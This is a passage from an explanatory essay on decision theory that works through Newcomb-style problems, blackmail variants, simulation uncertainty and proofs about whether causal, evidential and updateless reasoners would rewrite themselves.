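The agent may not be entitled to assume, as it has so far, that it is the real agent and not an instance being run to predict it. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a predictor could forecast human choices almost perfectly only by simulating the person's thoughts in detail. He assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. The simulated person would then be conscious and unable to tell that it was simulated.

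A person who faces Newcomb's problem and knows that the predictor works in this way should be unsure which of the two they are. If they are real, taking one box costs them $1,000. If they are simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. With equal credence in each, one-boxing is better by

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

This calculation is causal, and it makes a CDT agent one-box without any rewriting. Cooper and colleagues give the same figure and trace the idea to several earlier writers, including Neal in 2006. Any credence above 1 in 1,001 that it is inside the scan is enough, so the agent does not need equal credence. The time of the scan no longer matters, because an agent that may be inside the 6:59 scan has a causal reason to leave out the exception.

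The same reasoning works in Retro Blackmail if the researcher predicts the agent by running the original program. Let c be the agent's credence that it is the researcher's instance. If it is, accepting the patch causes the researcher to hold back the virus, which saves the real agent at least $100 million. If it is the real agent, accepting costs at most $50 million. So it should accept whenever

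100c > 50(1 − c), that is, whenever c > ⅓

If an agent thinks it is equally likely to be real or not, accepting is better by at least $25 million. The result that no successor of CDT resists Retro Blackmail therefore holds only for agents that are confident enough that they are real.

If c is positive but below one third, the agent's best choice depends on what it expects its counterpart to do. If it is sure the counterpart will accept the patch, it accepts too, because accepting costs it nothing if it is real and saves $150 million if it is simulated. If it is sure the counterpart will decline, it declines. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, and the agent can't select the better one by causal reasoning alone.

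How to set the credence is disputed. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that tosses a coin and then either simulates the agent or fills the box at random, which makes it right 75 per cent of the time. On one view of such cases, the agent should give a probability of ¼ to being simulated, and on another, ⅓. Both are far above what one-boxing requires in Newcomb's problem. Retro Blackmail requires a higher credence than Newcomb's problem does, so the choice between rules for assigning credence could decide whether an agent accepts the patch.

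The reply also depends on what the simulated agent cares about. Neal points out that if it is indifferent to the real person, it should decide as though it were real, since otherwise nothing it does matters to it, and CDT then recommends two-boxing as before. He finds such indifference bizarre in a being whose thoughts are nearly identical to the real person's. The copying example also depends on what the agents care about. Suppose that at t = 3 neither machine knows whether it is the original, and both want the *original's* payoff to be high. With probability ½ an agent is the original, and cooperating lowers the original's payoff by 1. With probability ½ it is the copy, and cooperating raises the original's payoff by 2. Cooperating therefore raises the original's expected payoff by ½, and a causal reasoner would now accept the rewrite. But Soares and Fallenstein stipulate that each agent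 cares only about its own payoff. Cooperating then lowers an agent's payoff by 1 whichever machine it is, so being unsure which it is makes no difference.

An agent must also be unable to tell itself apart from its counterpart. Cooper and colleagues mention twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear shoes of different colours. A twin who can see her shoes knows which twin she is, so under CDT she should defect. Similarly, a trading program with years of private records might know that it is not a simulation, because a researcher with only its original code could not have reproduced those records. But a program is much easier to simulate than a person. Neal observes that a predictor could exactly duplicate an artificial agent on a digital computer, along with its surroundings if they were artificial too. He leaves open whether the right choice for such an agent is the same as for a human.

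Cooper and colleagues study when beliefs of this kind can lead CDT to endorse the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance. They represent each predictor or twin by a function from the probabilities of the agent's actions to the probabilities of the predictor's or twin's actions. If these functions are differentiable, the agent can divide its credence among the things that depend on it so that CDT endorses that policy, though CDT may also endorse worse ones, as in the blackmail case with a low c. If the functions can jump, no reasonable rule for dividing credence always works. By a reasonable rule they mean, roughly, one that gives some credence to being any exact copy that may exist and none to being in a situation that never arises.

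Many predictors do not simulate the agent. Neal describes forecasts based on statistical categories, such as a person's background or reading habits, and maintains that CDT rightly recommends two-boxing against them. The researcher who blackmails the agent in Retro Blackmail could also do without a simulation. The researcher could see from the source code that the agent follows CDT, work through Soares and Fallenstein's argument on paper, and conclude that the agent will decline the patch and pay. That proof contains no deliberating agent that the real agent could suspect itself of being. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with a prediction even when it involves no simulation, if the prediction is sure to match its action. A causal reasoner that adopts this suggestion can accept the patch and keep its decision theory, because it has changed only its beliefs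 about which thing in the world it is.

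## What an evidential reasoner would turn itself into

An evidential reasoner already takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with an exact copy of itself, so neither problem gives it a reason to change. It does have a reason to change if somebody can choose which news it receives, as in a case Soares and Fallenstein call Evidential Blackmail.

### Evidential Blackmail

An artificial agent has made a fortune on the stock market. It hears rumours about the chief executive of a company in which it has invested, and it gives a 0.4 per cent chance to a scandal that would force a resignation and cost the agent $150 million. A researcher known for honesty has the agent's source code and can predict it perfectly. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, works out whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message, and sends the message in just two cases:

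- there is no scandal and the agent would pay;
- there is a scandal and the agent would refuse.

The message explains this procedure, doesn't reveal which case holds, and asks for the $100 million.

Once the message has arrived, an EDT agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. Paying is better news by $50 million, so it pays. A causal reasoner refuses, because paying can't change whether the scandal has happened and would only add $100 million to its losses.

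Before any message arrives, the same evidential reasoner can compare policies. An agent that would pay gets the message whenever there is no scandal. An agent that would refuse gets it only when there is one. The expected losses are

Pay on receiving the message: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

Refuse on receiving the message: 0.996 × $0 + 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

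An evidential reasoner that can rewrite itself before it hears from the researcher will therefore make itself refuse, and it would pay any amount under $99.6 million to do so.

The researcher makes no threat and can neither cause nor prevent the scandal. Let s be the probability of the scandal, L the loss it would bring and D the sum demanded. An EDT agent who receives the message pays whenever D is less than L. Before any message arrives, a policy of paying costs (1 − s)D more on average than a policy of refusing. L limits how much the researcher can demand, but the scheme is most profitable when the scandal is unlikely, because an agent who would pay then receives the message almost every time.

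Yudkowsky and Soares retell the problem as XOR Blackmail, with a rumour of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage and a demand for $1,000. ("XOR" means "exclusive or", so exactly one of the two cases holds.) They think philosophers should abandon the smoking lesion and use problems like this one, because neither the tickle defence nor ratification helps EDT here. An agent that is almost sure it will refuse, and so almost sure it has termites, still treats paying as evidence that it has none, and so does an agent that is sure it will pay. EDT avoids paying only if the agent gives paying a probability of zero and so cannot evaluate it.

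Suspecting that it is a simulation may help the agent more than knowing itself well. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, points out that this suspicion makes an agent's reasoning "more updateless". Suppose the researcher runs the simulation whether or not there is a scandal, and the agent cares about the real agent's money even if it is itself the simulation. Some instance of the agent then reads the message in every case, so a scandal remains possible after reading it, and so does the absence of one. If the agent leaves the chance of a scandal at 0.4 per cent, it expects to lose $100.2 million by paying and $0.6 million by refusing, just as it did before reading the message, and it refuses. If it gives extra weight to cases in which more instances read the message, the expected losses become about $100.1 million and $1.2 million, and it still refuses.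 If the researcher predicts the agent's choice without simulating it, an EDT agent still pays.

An EDT agent can also want to bind itself when nobody predicts anything. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses an example Briggs published in 2010. Scientists toss a fair coin on Sunday and put Beauty to sleep. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't tell which awakening she is in. On Sunday they offer her a bet that wins, say, $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, which is worth $1.50 to her. At each awakening they offer her another bet, which loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails.

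Suppose that on waking she thinks tails twice as likely as heads, because tails brings twice as many awakenings. As an evidential reasoner, she also expects that if she accepts now, she accepts at every awakening. Accepting is then worth

⅓ × (−$19) + ⅔ × (2 × $6) ≈ $1.67

So she accepts, and the two sets of bets together lose her $2 however the coin lands. She can foresee this on Sunday, and would bind herself to take only the first bet. The result depends on how she forms her beliefs, since she would turn the second bet down if, on waking, she gave each side of the coin a probability of one half.

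*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* denies that such cases show a mistake in EDT. EDT recommends committing to a policy when the agent has the chance. An agent that never had the chance, or let it pass, can choose only among its present options and need not act as if it had committed. On this view, a person can fully endorse EDT and still expect an evidential reasoner to replace it at the first opportunity.

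### Forecasts made before the rewriting

An evidential parent judges a policy for its successor by conditioning on having installed it, while a causal parent models the installation as an intervention. This difference changes how the successor treats forecasts made before it existed.

*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* illustrates the difference with a variant of counterfactual mugging. After the agent has rewritten itself, Omega appears, says the coin landed heads and asks for money. It also says it made its prediction before the rewriting. The causal reasoner's successor refuses because the rewriting can't have caused the prediction, but the evidential reasoner's successor can still pay because the rewriting was evidence of what Omega had predicted.

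This example uses the version in which the agent pays $10 on heads to receive $100 on tails. Omega makes its forecast on Sunday, the agent rewrites itself on Monday, and the coin is tossed on Tuesday. The probability that Omega forecast payment is p₁ if the agent installs a policy of paying and p₀ if it installs a policy of refusing.

Install paying: ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100p₁

Install refusing: ½ × $100p₀

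Paying is better if p₁ − p₀ exceeds 0.1. For the causal parent, p₁ and p₀ are equal, so it rewrites itself to refuse. If Omega is a perfect predictor that foresaw the rewriting, the evidential parent sets p₁ to 1 and p₀ to 0, so it values paying at $45 and refusing at $0.

The same reasoning protects an evidential reasoner from Retro Blackmail if it rewrites itself before learning whether the researcher has released the virus. If it accepts the patch, it expects that the instance started from its original code also accepts, that there is no virus, and that it loses nothing. If it declines, it expects the instance to decline too and to have to pay the $100 million itself. It therefore accepts the patch, whereas CDT would not install any successor that resists this threat.

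The evidential reasoner's successor refuses to pay after some early forecasts. If Omega looked on Sunday only at how the old program would respond to heads, and ignored the possibility that the agent would rewrite itself, then it forecast refusal whatever the parent later installed. In that case p₁ and p₀ are both zero, and the successor refuses. The two probabilities are also equal if the parent learns Omega's forecast before rewriting itself. In general, an evidential parent's successor ignores a forecast if the rewriting was no evidence about it, given what the parent already knew.

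The parent's knowledge also limits the successor in other ways. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* describes an agent that first hears of Omega's deal after the coin has landed heads as "born into" the problem. Such an agent has no reason to install a policy of paying. Likewise, once the researcher's message has arrived in Evidential Blackmail, installing a policy of refusal would be evidence of a scandal, so the evidential reasoner pays. The essay concludes that no successor chosen in this way is updateless about facts the parent already knew. The same is true of mathematical facts. If Omega's bet depends on the trillionth digit of π, a parent that hasn't worked out the digit can bind its successor to pay even if the successor later works it out, but a parent that knows it has lost the bet gains nothing by doing so.

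Rewriting itself may also give an agent misleading evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent that can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray reverses its choice, and it then needs a $1,000 check-up. If the agent is almost certain that it will take the $1, it treats taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has struck, which would mean a net loss of $900. So it takes the $1, as it expected.

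An evidential reasoner could fall into the same trap when it considers a rewrite. If it is convinced that it rewrites itself only when damaged, it would treat rewriting itself to refuse blackmail as a sign of damage. If that damage would cost more than the $99.6 million at stake in Evidential Blackmail, it keeps EDT and continues to pay. The usual claim that EDT would replace itself assumes that a rewrite is not evidence of something bad in this way.

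### Alice and Bob choose their agents

In the problems above, the successor does what updateless EDT would do if it started from the parent's beliefs. But Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that the two are different procedures, and he gives a case without predictors in which they act differently.

He begins with two reasons why agents might cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma without any causal contact. An agent may think that it resembles its counterpart, so that its own cooperation makes the counterpart's more likely. Or it may think that the counterpart is predicting it and will reward cooperation. Finnveden sets the second reason aside with what he calls the "no prediction" assumption. Alice can't affect Bob's beliefs about her, except through whatever connection exists between her choice and the single choice that Bob is making. In symbols, let O be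 anything Bob might observe, other than his own choice and its effects, and let x and y be any two actions open to Alice. Then, by Alice's prior,

P(O | Alice does x) = P(O | Alice does y)

He notes that the name is a little misleading, because the assumption also rules out Bob seeing Alice's action or anything correlated with it. He also assumes that agents' choices are correlated only because the agents think they may be following similar algorithms.

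Alice and Bob each choose an agent to deploy, and the two agents then play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other side $10. One option is a "defect-bot", which never pays. The other, which Finnveden calls UEDT, follows updateless EDT. It uses the prior of the person who deployed it to calculate that person's expected utility given that it pays and given that it doesn't, then does whichever is better. By both Alice's and Bob's priors, two UEDT agents would almost certainly make the same choice.

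Alice follows EDT. She thinks Bob equally likely to deploy either candidate. She also thinks that her choice of candidate is no evidence about which one Bob deploys, or about what any deployed agent will do. To decide, she first works out how a UEDT agent of hers would behave. By its reckoning, if it pays, Bob's agent also pays provided that it is a UEDT agent, and if it doesn't pay, neither does Bob's:

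UEDT pays: −$1 + ½ × $10 = $4

UEDT doesn't pay: about $0

So it would pay. Now let k be the probability that Bob's agent pays. By Alice's beliefs, k is the same whichever candidate she deploys:

Deploy UEDT: $10k − $1

Deploy the defect-bot: $10k

She expects Bob's agent to pay if it is a UEDT agent, so k is about one half. Deploying a UEDT agent is then worth $4 and deploying the defect-bot is worth $5, so she deploys the defect-bot. If Bob reasons the same way, he deploys one too, and neither of them receives anything. If both had deployed UEDT agents, each would have ended up with $9.

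Alice and the UEDT agent use the same prior and want the same thing, but they condition on different events. The agent's paying is evidence that Bob's agent pays, whereas Alice's deploying an agent that pays is not. With all probabilities taken from the parent, the two procedures are

Updateless EDT: do the x that maximises E(U | the successor does x)

Son of EDT: carry out the π that maximises E(U | the parent installs π)

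The two procedures agree when the parent's choice is as good evidence about the rest of the world as the successor's choice. In counterfactual mugging, if the predictor foresaw both the rewriting and the payment, its forecast is correlated with each of them, so both procedures pay.

Alice's beliefs may look contrived, since they make the agents' choices match while their parents' choices are unrelated. But this could easily happen if Alice follows EDT, Bob decides by tossing a coin, and both obtain their UEDT agents from the same manufacturer. If Bob were another evidential reasoner in Alice's position, her choice probably would be evidence about his. Let d be the amount by which her deploying UEDT raises the probability that he does too. She then gains $10d and pays $1, so she deploys UEDT if d exceeds 0.1. Her agent would then pay Bob because Alice's choice was correlated with his. (If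 the agents could also inspect each other before playing, UEDT would be much the better choice, but the assumption excludes this.)

This one case shows that EDT's successor is not always updateless EDT. Finnveden also suspects that, in general, the successor cooperates on the basis of its parent's correlations and never on the basis of its own. The formula for the parent's choice gives this some support, because it doesn't include correlations that the successor has and the parent lacks. The argument doesn't obviously depend on the parent being updateful, so it may also apply to parents that already follow UDT.

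If the claim is right, an evidential reasoner has a further reason not to leave its later choices to EDT. Its later self will have learned new things by the time it chooses, and its choices may be correlated with those of different agents. Under EDT, the later self would then make sacrifices to benefit agents whose behaviour was never correlated with the original reasoner's. It might also stop helping agents whose help the original reasoner was counting on.

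### Evidence about the parent's correlations

A parent may not know how closely others are correlated with it, but its successor may be able to find out. For example, Alice may know which algorithms resemble hers but not which of them Bob runs. Finnveden measures the correlation by how much Alice's taking an action raises the probability, under her prior, that Bob takes the corresponding action. He calls this increase, which was d above, her acausal influence on Bob.

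In symmetrical cases the successor behaves much as common sense would suggest. Let Alice and Bob each be able to pay $1 to send the other $3. Some fact e, which either of them can check, settles whether their influence on each other is 0.5 or 0.1, and they think the two equally likely. Paying without checking is worth

½ × (0.5 × $3 − $1) + ½ × (0.1 × $3 − $1) = −$0.10

A policy of checking first and paying only if the influence is 0.5 is worth ½ × $0.50 = $0.25, minus the cost of checking. The parents would therefore want their successors to check whenever checking costs each of them less than 25 cents. More generally, Finnveden shows that in symmetrical cases agents buy any sufficiently cheap evidence that could reveal whether a deal is worth making.

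When influence runs in only one direction, the results are less familiar. Add a third agent, Carol, and let each of the three be able to pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice thinks that she has an influence of 0.5 on Bob and none on Carol. Bob has the same influence on Carol alone, and Carol has it on Alice alone. (Such beliefs could arise if each of them had already seen some evidence of what one of the others chose.)

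If Alice sends money to Bob, this is evidence that Bob sends money to Carol, because Bob's relation to Carol is the same as Alice's to Bob. Alice then loses her dollar and gains nothing. If she sends money to Carol instead, this is evidence that Bob sends money to Alice, so her expected net gain is 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Each of the three therefore helps the agent that can influence it, not the agent it can influence.

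Finnveden then lets the agents buy information for 10 cents an item. Alice's influence on Bob is now 1 if a fact a is true and 0 if it is false. Facts b and c determine Bob's influence on Carol and Carol's influence on Alice in the same way. Each fact has an even chance of being true, independently of the others. Each agent commits to a full policy, which states what it will check and when it will send money. The table gives the value to Alice of three policies, assuming that Bob follows the corresponding policy if she influences him.

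| Alice's policy | Expected outlay, with any check | Expected receipts from Bob | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send to Carol without checking | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Check a, and send to Carol if Alice influences Bob | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Check c, and send to Carol if Carol influences Alice | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

Checking a saves Alice money when she has no influence on Bob. But if she does influence him, Bob adopts the same policy and helps her only if he influences Carol, which halves what she receives. If Alice checks c instead, Bob's corresponding policy is to help her only if she influences him. She loses nothing from that condition, because it fails only when her choice makes no difference to his. An evidential parent in this position therefore wants its successor to find out who could influence the parent, and to help those agents.

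The arithmetic establishes this for three agents under the "no prediction" assumption. Finnveden says that extending it to larger groups is speculation. If it did hold for them, an agent would never need to investigate whom it can influence, except where this bears on some other question, such as who can influence it. He calls this conclusion "quite wild" and says it still puzzles him, though the symmetrical cases reassure him somewhat. He also thinks the conclusion depends on the "no prediction" assumption. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, an agent probably does care whether Omega predicts well.

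The successor must estimate these influences without using its knowledge of what its parent chose. If it takes Alice's choice as given when it estimates Carol's influence on Alice, that choice is certain whatever Carol does, so the influence comes out as zero. The successor would then help nobody, and a parent that expected this would lose the cooperation it was hoping for.

Other evidence is less dangerous. Let x and y be two things Carol might do, let x′ be the action of Alice's that corresponds to x, and let e range over the possible results of some investigation. By the "no prediction" assumption, Carol's choice doesn't change the probability of any result, so that P(e | x) = P(e | y) = P(e). It follows that

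Σ P(e) · [P(x′ | x, e) − P(x′ | y, e)] = P(x′ | x) − P(x′ | y)

The left side is the influence Alice should expect to attribute to Carol after investigating, and the right side is the influence she attributes to Carol now. Finnveden proves that the two are equal. Investigating can raise or lower Alice's estimate, but on average it doesn't change it. So the successor will help Carol more in some cases and less in others, but it won't predictably abandon her. Finnveden goes on to say that the successor may use any evidence that isn't causally downstream of the parent's own choice, but he calls this a guess.

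He does not know exactly which algorithm the successor would run. Part of the difficulty is that Alice might know all about both algorithms and still not know what probabilities to assign, because she is unsure what makes two decisions correlated. Thinking further would then give her evidence, but standard probability theory has no good account of learning by thinking.

The successor might also learn too much about its own bargaining position. If Alice and Bob each have an even chance of becoming powerful, both may gain from a deal in which whoever becomes powerful helps the other. Once Alice knows that she is the powerful one, EDT gives her no reason to keep her side of the deal. An evidential parent would want its successor to keep such deals anyway. Finnveden expects this problem to be fairly easy, but he knows of no neat algorithm that solves it.

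How much the successor would do for others depends on which agents its parent was correlated with. According to evidential cooperation in large worlds, an agent that accepts a theory such as EDT should act on a compromise between its own values and those of other agents, however distant, that make decisions in a similar way. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that this idea gives much practical guidance, at least to humans and early AI systems. He sketches a model in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values. On that model, EDT's successor would mostly help agents that share its parent's values, and would give up little for others.

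## Whether updateless theories would leave themselves unchanged

An updateless agent already does what it would have wanted to bind itself to do, so it seems to have no reason to rewrite itself. But Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) called it only a conjecture that such an agent would leave itself unchanged, because he knew of no proof. The following March, Demski and colleagues published several proofs, which they describe as sketches.

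They say that a property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it, as one tile repeats across a plane. Earlier work on tiling dealt with agents that act only on what they can prove, and a theorem of the logician Martin Löb was an obstacle for them. Roughly, a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so an agent that relies on such a system struggles to certify a successor that relies on the same one. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that this obstacle does not arise for agents that reason with probabilities. The new theorems are about such agents, which maximise expected utility under one of two versions of UDT.

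### One response at a time, or the whole policy

The updateless formula given earlier, which settles the whole policy at once, is UDT 1.1. Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, also takes its probabilities from the prior but settles only the response to the observation at hand:

UDT 1.0: on observing x, do the a that maximises E(U | my response to x is a)

The entry on *updateless decision theory* describes UDT 1.0 as what remains of EDT's formula when the agent stops conditioning on its observations.

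Demski and colleagues use a two-button problem to distinguish the two versions. An experimenter asks an agent to press red or green, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and one of each earns nothing. The agent knows these terms in both rounds.

A UDT 1.1 agent compares four policies, sees that green in both rounds is worth the most, and presses green twice. A UDT 1.0 agent considers one round at a time, so it needs a probability g that it presses green in the other round. Suppose its prior treats the two responses as independent. Then the buttons are worth

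Green: $10g

Red: $5(1 − g)

Red is better if g is below one third. An agent that expects itself to press red therefore does so in both rounds and collects $5, so its expectation is correct.

If the agent could not tell the rounds apart, a single response would cover both and UDT 1.0 would choose green. It would also choose green if its prior made the two responses likely enough to match. But no such correlation helps in the example Dai used to expose the fault in 2010. Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy chooses A or B without communicating, and each gets $10 if the choices differ and nothing if they match. Both options are worth nothing if choosing A implies that the other copy chooses A, and $10 if it implies that the other copy chooses B. Either way the options tie, and both copies break the tie in the same way, so their choices match. Under UDT 1.1, each copy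 instead compares rules that cover both numbers. The rule "1 takes A, 2 takes B" and its reverse tie for best. The copies again break the tie in the same way, but this time they pick the same rule and so choose differently.

UDT 1.0 is therefore not always a fixed point. Suppose the agent with the buttons is almost sure that it will press red twice, and somebody offers to rewrite it before the first round. Installing "press green in both rounds" is worth $10 and carrying on unchanged is worth about $5, so it accepts.

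*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* makes a similar criticism of FDT. Somebody copies an agent and makes one copy a guard and the other an inmate, at random. Each learns its role, and they play a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | inmate 3, guard 4 | inmate −5, guard 6 |
| Inmate defects | inmate 5, guard −4 | inmate −1, guard 0 |

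Under the FDT formula, the guard sets the output of its decision function for the input "guard", which leaves the output for "inmate" unchanged. The guard therefore does better by defecting, and by the same reasoning so does the inmate. Before the agent knows its role, it values cooperating in both roles at 3.5 and defecting in both at −0.5, so it would want to install a procedure that cooperates. The formula gives the same answer even if one deeper computation determines both outputs, because an intervention cuts the links that lead into whatever it sets. A reader replied that Yudkowsky and Soares mention a version of FDT that sets a whole policy, and the post now acknowledges that this version avoids the problem.

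### A short proof for whole policies

The theorem for UDT 1.1 requires only the formal fairness condition described earlier, which Demski and colleagues call Policy Fairness. Under this condition, a policy's value depends on its effective policy.

Take any policy m that includes some self-modification, and let e be its effective policy. Since e contains no self-modification, there is nothing in it to replace, and it is its own effective policy. So m and e have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness

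E(U | my policy is m) = E(U | my policy is e)

For every policy that rewrites the agent, another policy scores exactly as well without rewriting anything, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. In the earlier example of Tuesday's coin, rewiring on Monday is worth $45, and so is taking the same steps without rewiring and then paying.

This is stability in the weak sense. The agent might still rewrite itself if rewriting and staying the same were equally good, but its outward behaviour would be as good as any other, judged by its prior.

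Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because one calculation settles every response, which leaves no later decision for the agent to trust or distrust. They add that nobody could build a powerful agent this way, because a real agent has to do new thinking when it meets a new situation. They therefore want results that respect what Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, which says that an agent should be able to trust its later self without being able to predict what that later self will do.

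### Trusting choices that the agent has not yet made

UDT 1.0 fits this principle better, since it chooses each response only when the agent needs it. But the button example shows that it needs some guarantee that its separate choices won't conflict. The first theorem for UDT 1.0 provides this by assuming Policy Coordination as well as Policy Fairness. Under Policy Coordination, if a policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent will actually follow, the agent must rate each of that policy's responses, considered individually, at least as highly as its own response to the same observation.

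The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at some observation the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action to every ordinary one, so its actual policy contains that action. Policy Fairness implies that the effective policy is just as good overall as the actual one. Policy Coordination then implies that the agent rates the effective policy's response at that observation at least as highly as the self-modifying action. But that response is an ordinary action, which contradicts the strict preference.

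Policy Coordination rules out the agent that presses red twice. Pressing green twice is better overall for that agent, but in each round the agent rates green below red. Demski and colleagues think the argument relies too heavily on this assumption, because it comes close to stipulating that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They wanted the agent to reach this belief by reasoning about its decision procedure.

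Their second theorem for UDT 1.0 replaces both assumptions with five others:

- Limited Self-Modification: a self-modifying action changes exactly one response, to some other observation, and the response it installs is not itself a self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: a self-modifying action is worth the same as pretending to perform it, on the supposition that the agent's policy already contains the response it would have installed.
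- Faith in Joint Argmax: consider the best pair of responses to two observations. The agent expects at least as much from supposing that its second response is "whichever one belongs to the best pair" as it would if it knew which response that was.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the second response that looks best by itself is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions this leads to.

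In the earlier example, an agent could rewire itself on Monday to pay Omega on Tuesday. By Fine-Grained Fairness, rewiring is worth $45, the same as pretending to rewire when Tuesday's response is to pay. The best pair of an ordinary Monday act and a Tuesday response is worth at least that much. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects at least as much from the Monday act in that pair if it supposes only that Tuesday's response will be whichever one belongs to the pair. By Action Coordination, this is the response that UDT 1.0 picks on Tuesday. The agent already knows that it follows UDT 1.0, so it can drop the supposition. Some ordinary Monday act is therefore worth at least $45, and the agent has no reason to prefer rewiring. This argument doesn't require the agent to know that its Tuesday response will be to pay.

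An appendix contains an earlier version of this theorem, with a simpler form of faith and a stricter form of coordination. That version requires that learning one response never changes which other response is best. The button problem violates this even for an agent that presses green twice, because if it learned that it had pressed red in one round, it would do better to press red in the other. The main version requires only that the response that looks best alone belongs to the best pair. Green meets this requirement for an agent with g above one third, so the main version covers that agent.

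### Knowing how good a later choice will be

Demski and colleagues have doubts about Faith in Joint Argmax. It requires the agent to either know or overestimate how much the action it will choose is worth, even if it doesn't yet know which action that will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they think it almost violates the Vingean principle.

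Suppose that on Monday the agent is only 90 per cent sure that Tuesday's calculation will favour paying. Leaving the choice open is then worth 0.9 × $45 = $40.50, while rewiring itself to pay is still worth $45. The agent would therefore pay up to $4.50 for the rewrite, even though it follows UDT 1.0 and the problem is fair. An agent with unlimited computing power could predict its later choices and so would have no such doubt, but the Vingean principle is meant for agents that cannot predict theirs.

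The theorem also limits how an agent can modify itself, and Demski and colleagues expect that future work can relax these limits but probably not remove them. An agent that learns from experience cannot find out in any finite time how a permanent change to itself turns out. The proof also requires the agent to hold expectations about its own expectations, which can lead to paradox. Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a way to avoid the paradox, but no real computer could carry it out.

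Several of these difficulties stem from what Demski and colleagues call computational uncertainty, meaning being unsure of something that follows from what one already knows because one has not worked it out. They start from logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes, though the early probabilities can be almost anything. A classical Bayesian agent must never accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money, whereas under logical induction such bets only have to be hard to find.

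This is awkward for an updateless agent because it defers to its earliest beliefs. If those beliefs are arbitrary, the commitments it would have made are arbitrary too. Demski and colleagues want an agent that acts as if it had updated whenever doing so benefits it. They illustrate this with a new version of counterfactual mugging, in which Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Omega tosses the coin a few times as a demonstration before the toss that counts.

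Suppose that on tails Omega considers only what the agent would have done after seeing this same demonstration. If h is the probability of heads given the demonstration, a policy of paying after it is worth

−$10h + $100(1 − h)

UDT 1.1 pays if h is below 10/11. Ten heads in ten demonstration tosses would bring h to 11/12, so the agent would refuse. But if Omega's reward depends on how likely the agent is to pay across all the demonstrations it might have seen, UDT 1.1 pays even after ten heads, just as it would for a fair coin. UDT 1.1 therefore uses the evidence from the tosses if and only if Omega's reasoning does.

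Nobody has yet shown how to get the same behaviour when the evidence is the result of a calculation. One obstacle is defining what the agent observes when it thinks. Demski and colleagues suggest treating its whole state of belief as the observation. But a statement listing all the agent's current probabilities is far longer than any statement it has assigned a probability to, so the agent has no prior for that observation. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat devised a way around this size problem. Demski and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that his construction, with some further conditions on belief, would support a stability theorem for UDT 1.0.

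### Stable, but not the only stable theory

All these theorems start with an agent that already follows UDT. They do not show that a causal or evidential reasoner would become one.

They also do not show that UDT is the only fixed point. The proof for UDT 1.1 assumes only that the agent scores whole policies and gives the same score to any two with the same effective policy. Replacing "given that my policy is m" with "if I set my policy to m" makes the same argument work for updateless CDT, which defects against an exact copy. The argument also works for any prior, so two updateless agents with different priors can both be stable.

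Some of these agents would do badly. Demski's 2024 essay describes a prior that gives equal probability to being on Earth and being in a world of lizards, who reward agents for behaving as an updateful theory recommends. Suppose Omega offers its usual deal on Earth, and the lizards give L dollars to any agent that would refuse it. Under this prior, paying Omega is worth ½ × $45 and refusing is worth ½ × L. If L exceeds $45, a UDT agent refuses, even after seeing that it is on Earth. As long as the lizards respond only to the agent's behavior, Policy Fairness holds and the agent has no reason to rewrite itself.

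*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* uses this kind of worry to argue against a common case for UDT, which is that if an agent would stop updating as soon as it could, its builders might as well make it updateless from the start. The post replies that such an agent would make sacrifices for worlds that its builders already know are not real. It recommends that the agent keep updating at least until it knows as much as its builders do, even if this means preventing it from rewriting itself. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* adds that an updateless agent could follow a foolish strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. A proof that the agent is stable is not reassuring in that case, because it means the agent will not correct the mistake by rewriting itself.

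### Installing a choice and making it

The theorems also assume that a response the agent installs in advance is equivalent to one it makes when the time comes. Finnveden questions this. In his Alice and Bob case, Alice followed EDT and deployed a defect-bot, although an updateless EDT agent with her prior would have paid. In the discussion of Demski's essay, Finnveden argued that an updateless parent would have the same motive, and that the conjecture about UDT's stability is therefore probably false. The parent's choice of what to install and its later self's choice of what to do are separate decisions, which may be correlated with different things.

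Suppose Alice is updateless and considers binding her later self not to pay. Binding it is worth $5 to her, like deploying the defect-bot. If she only pretends to bind it and her later self chooses to refuse, that refusal is evidence that Bob's agent refuses too, so pretending is worth about nothing. Fine-Grained Fairness requires the two values to be equal.

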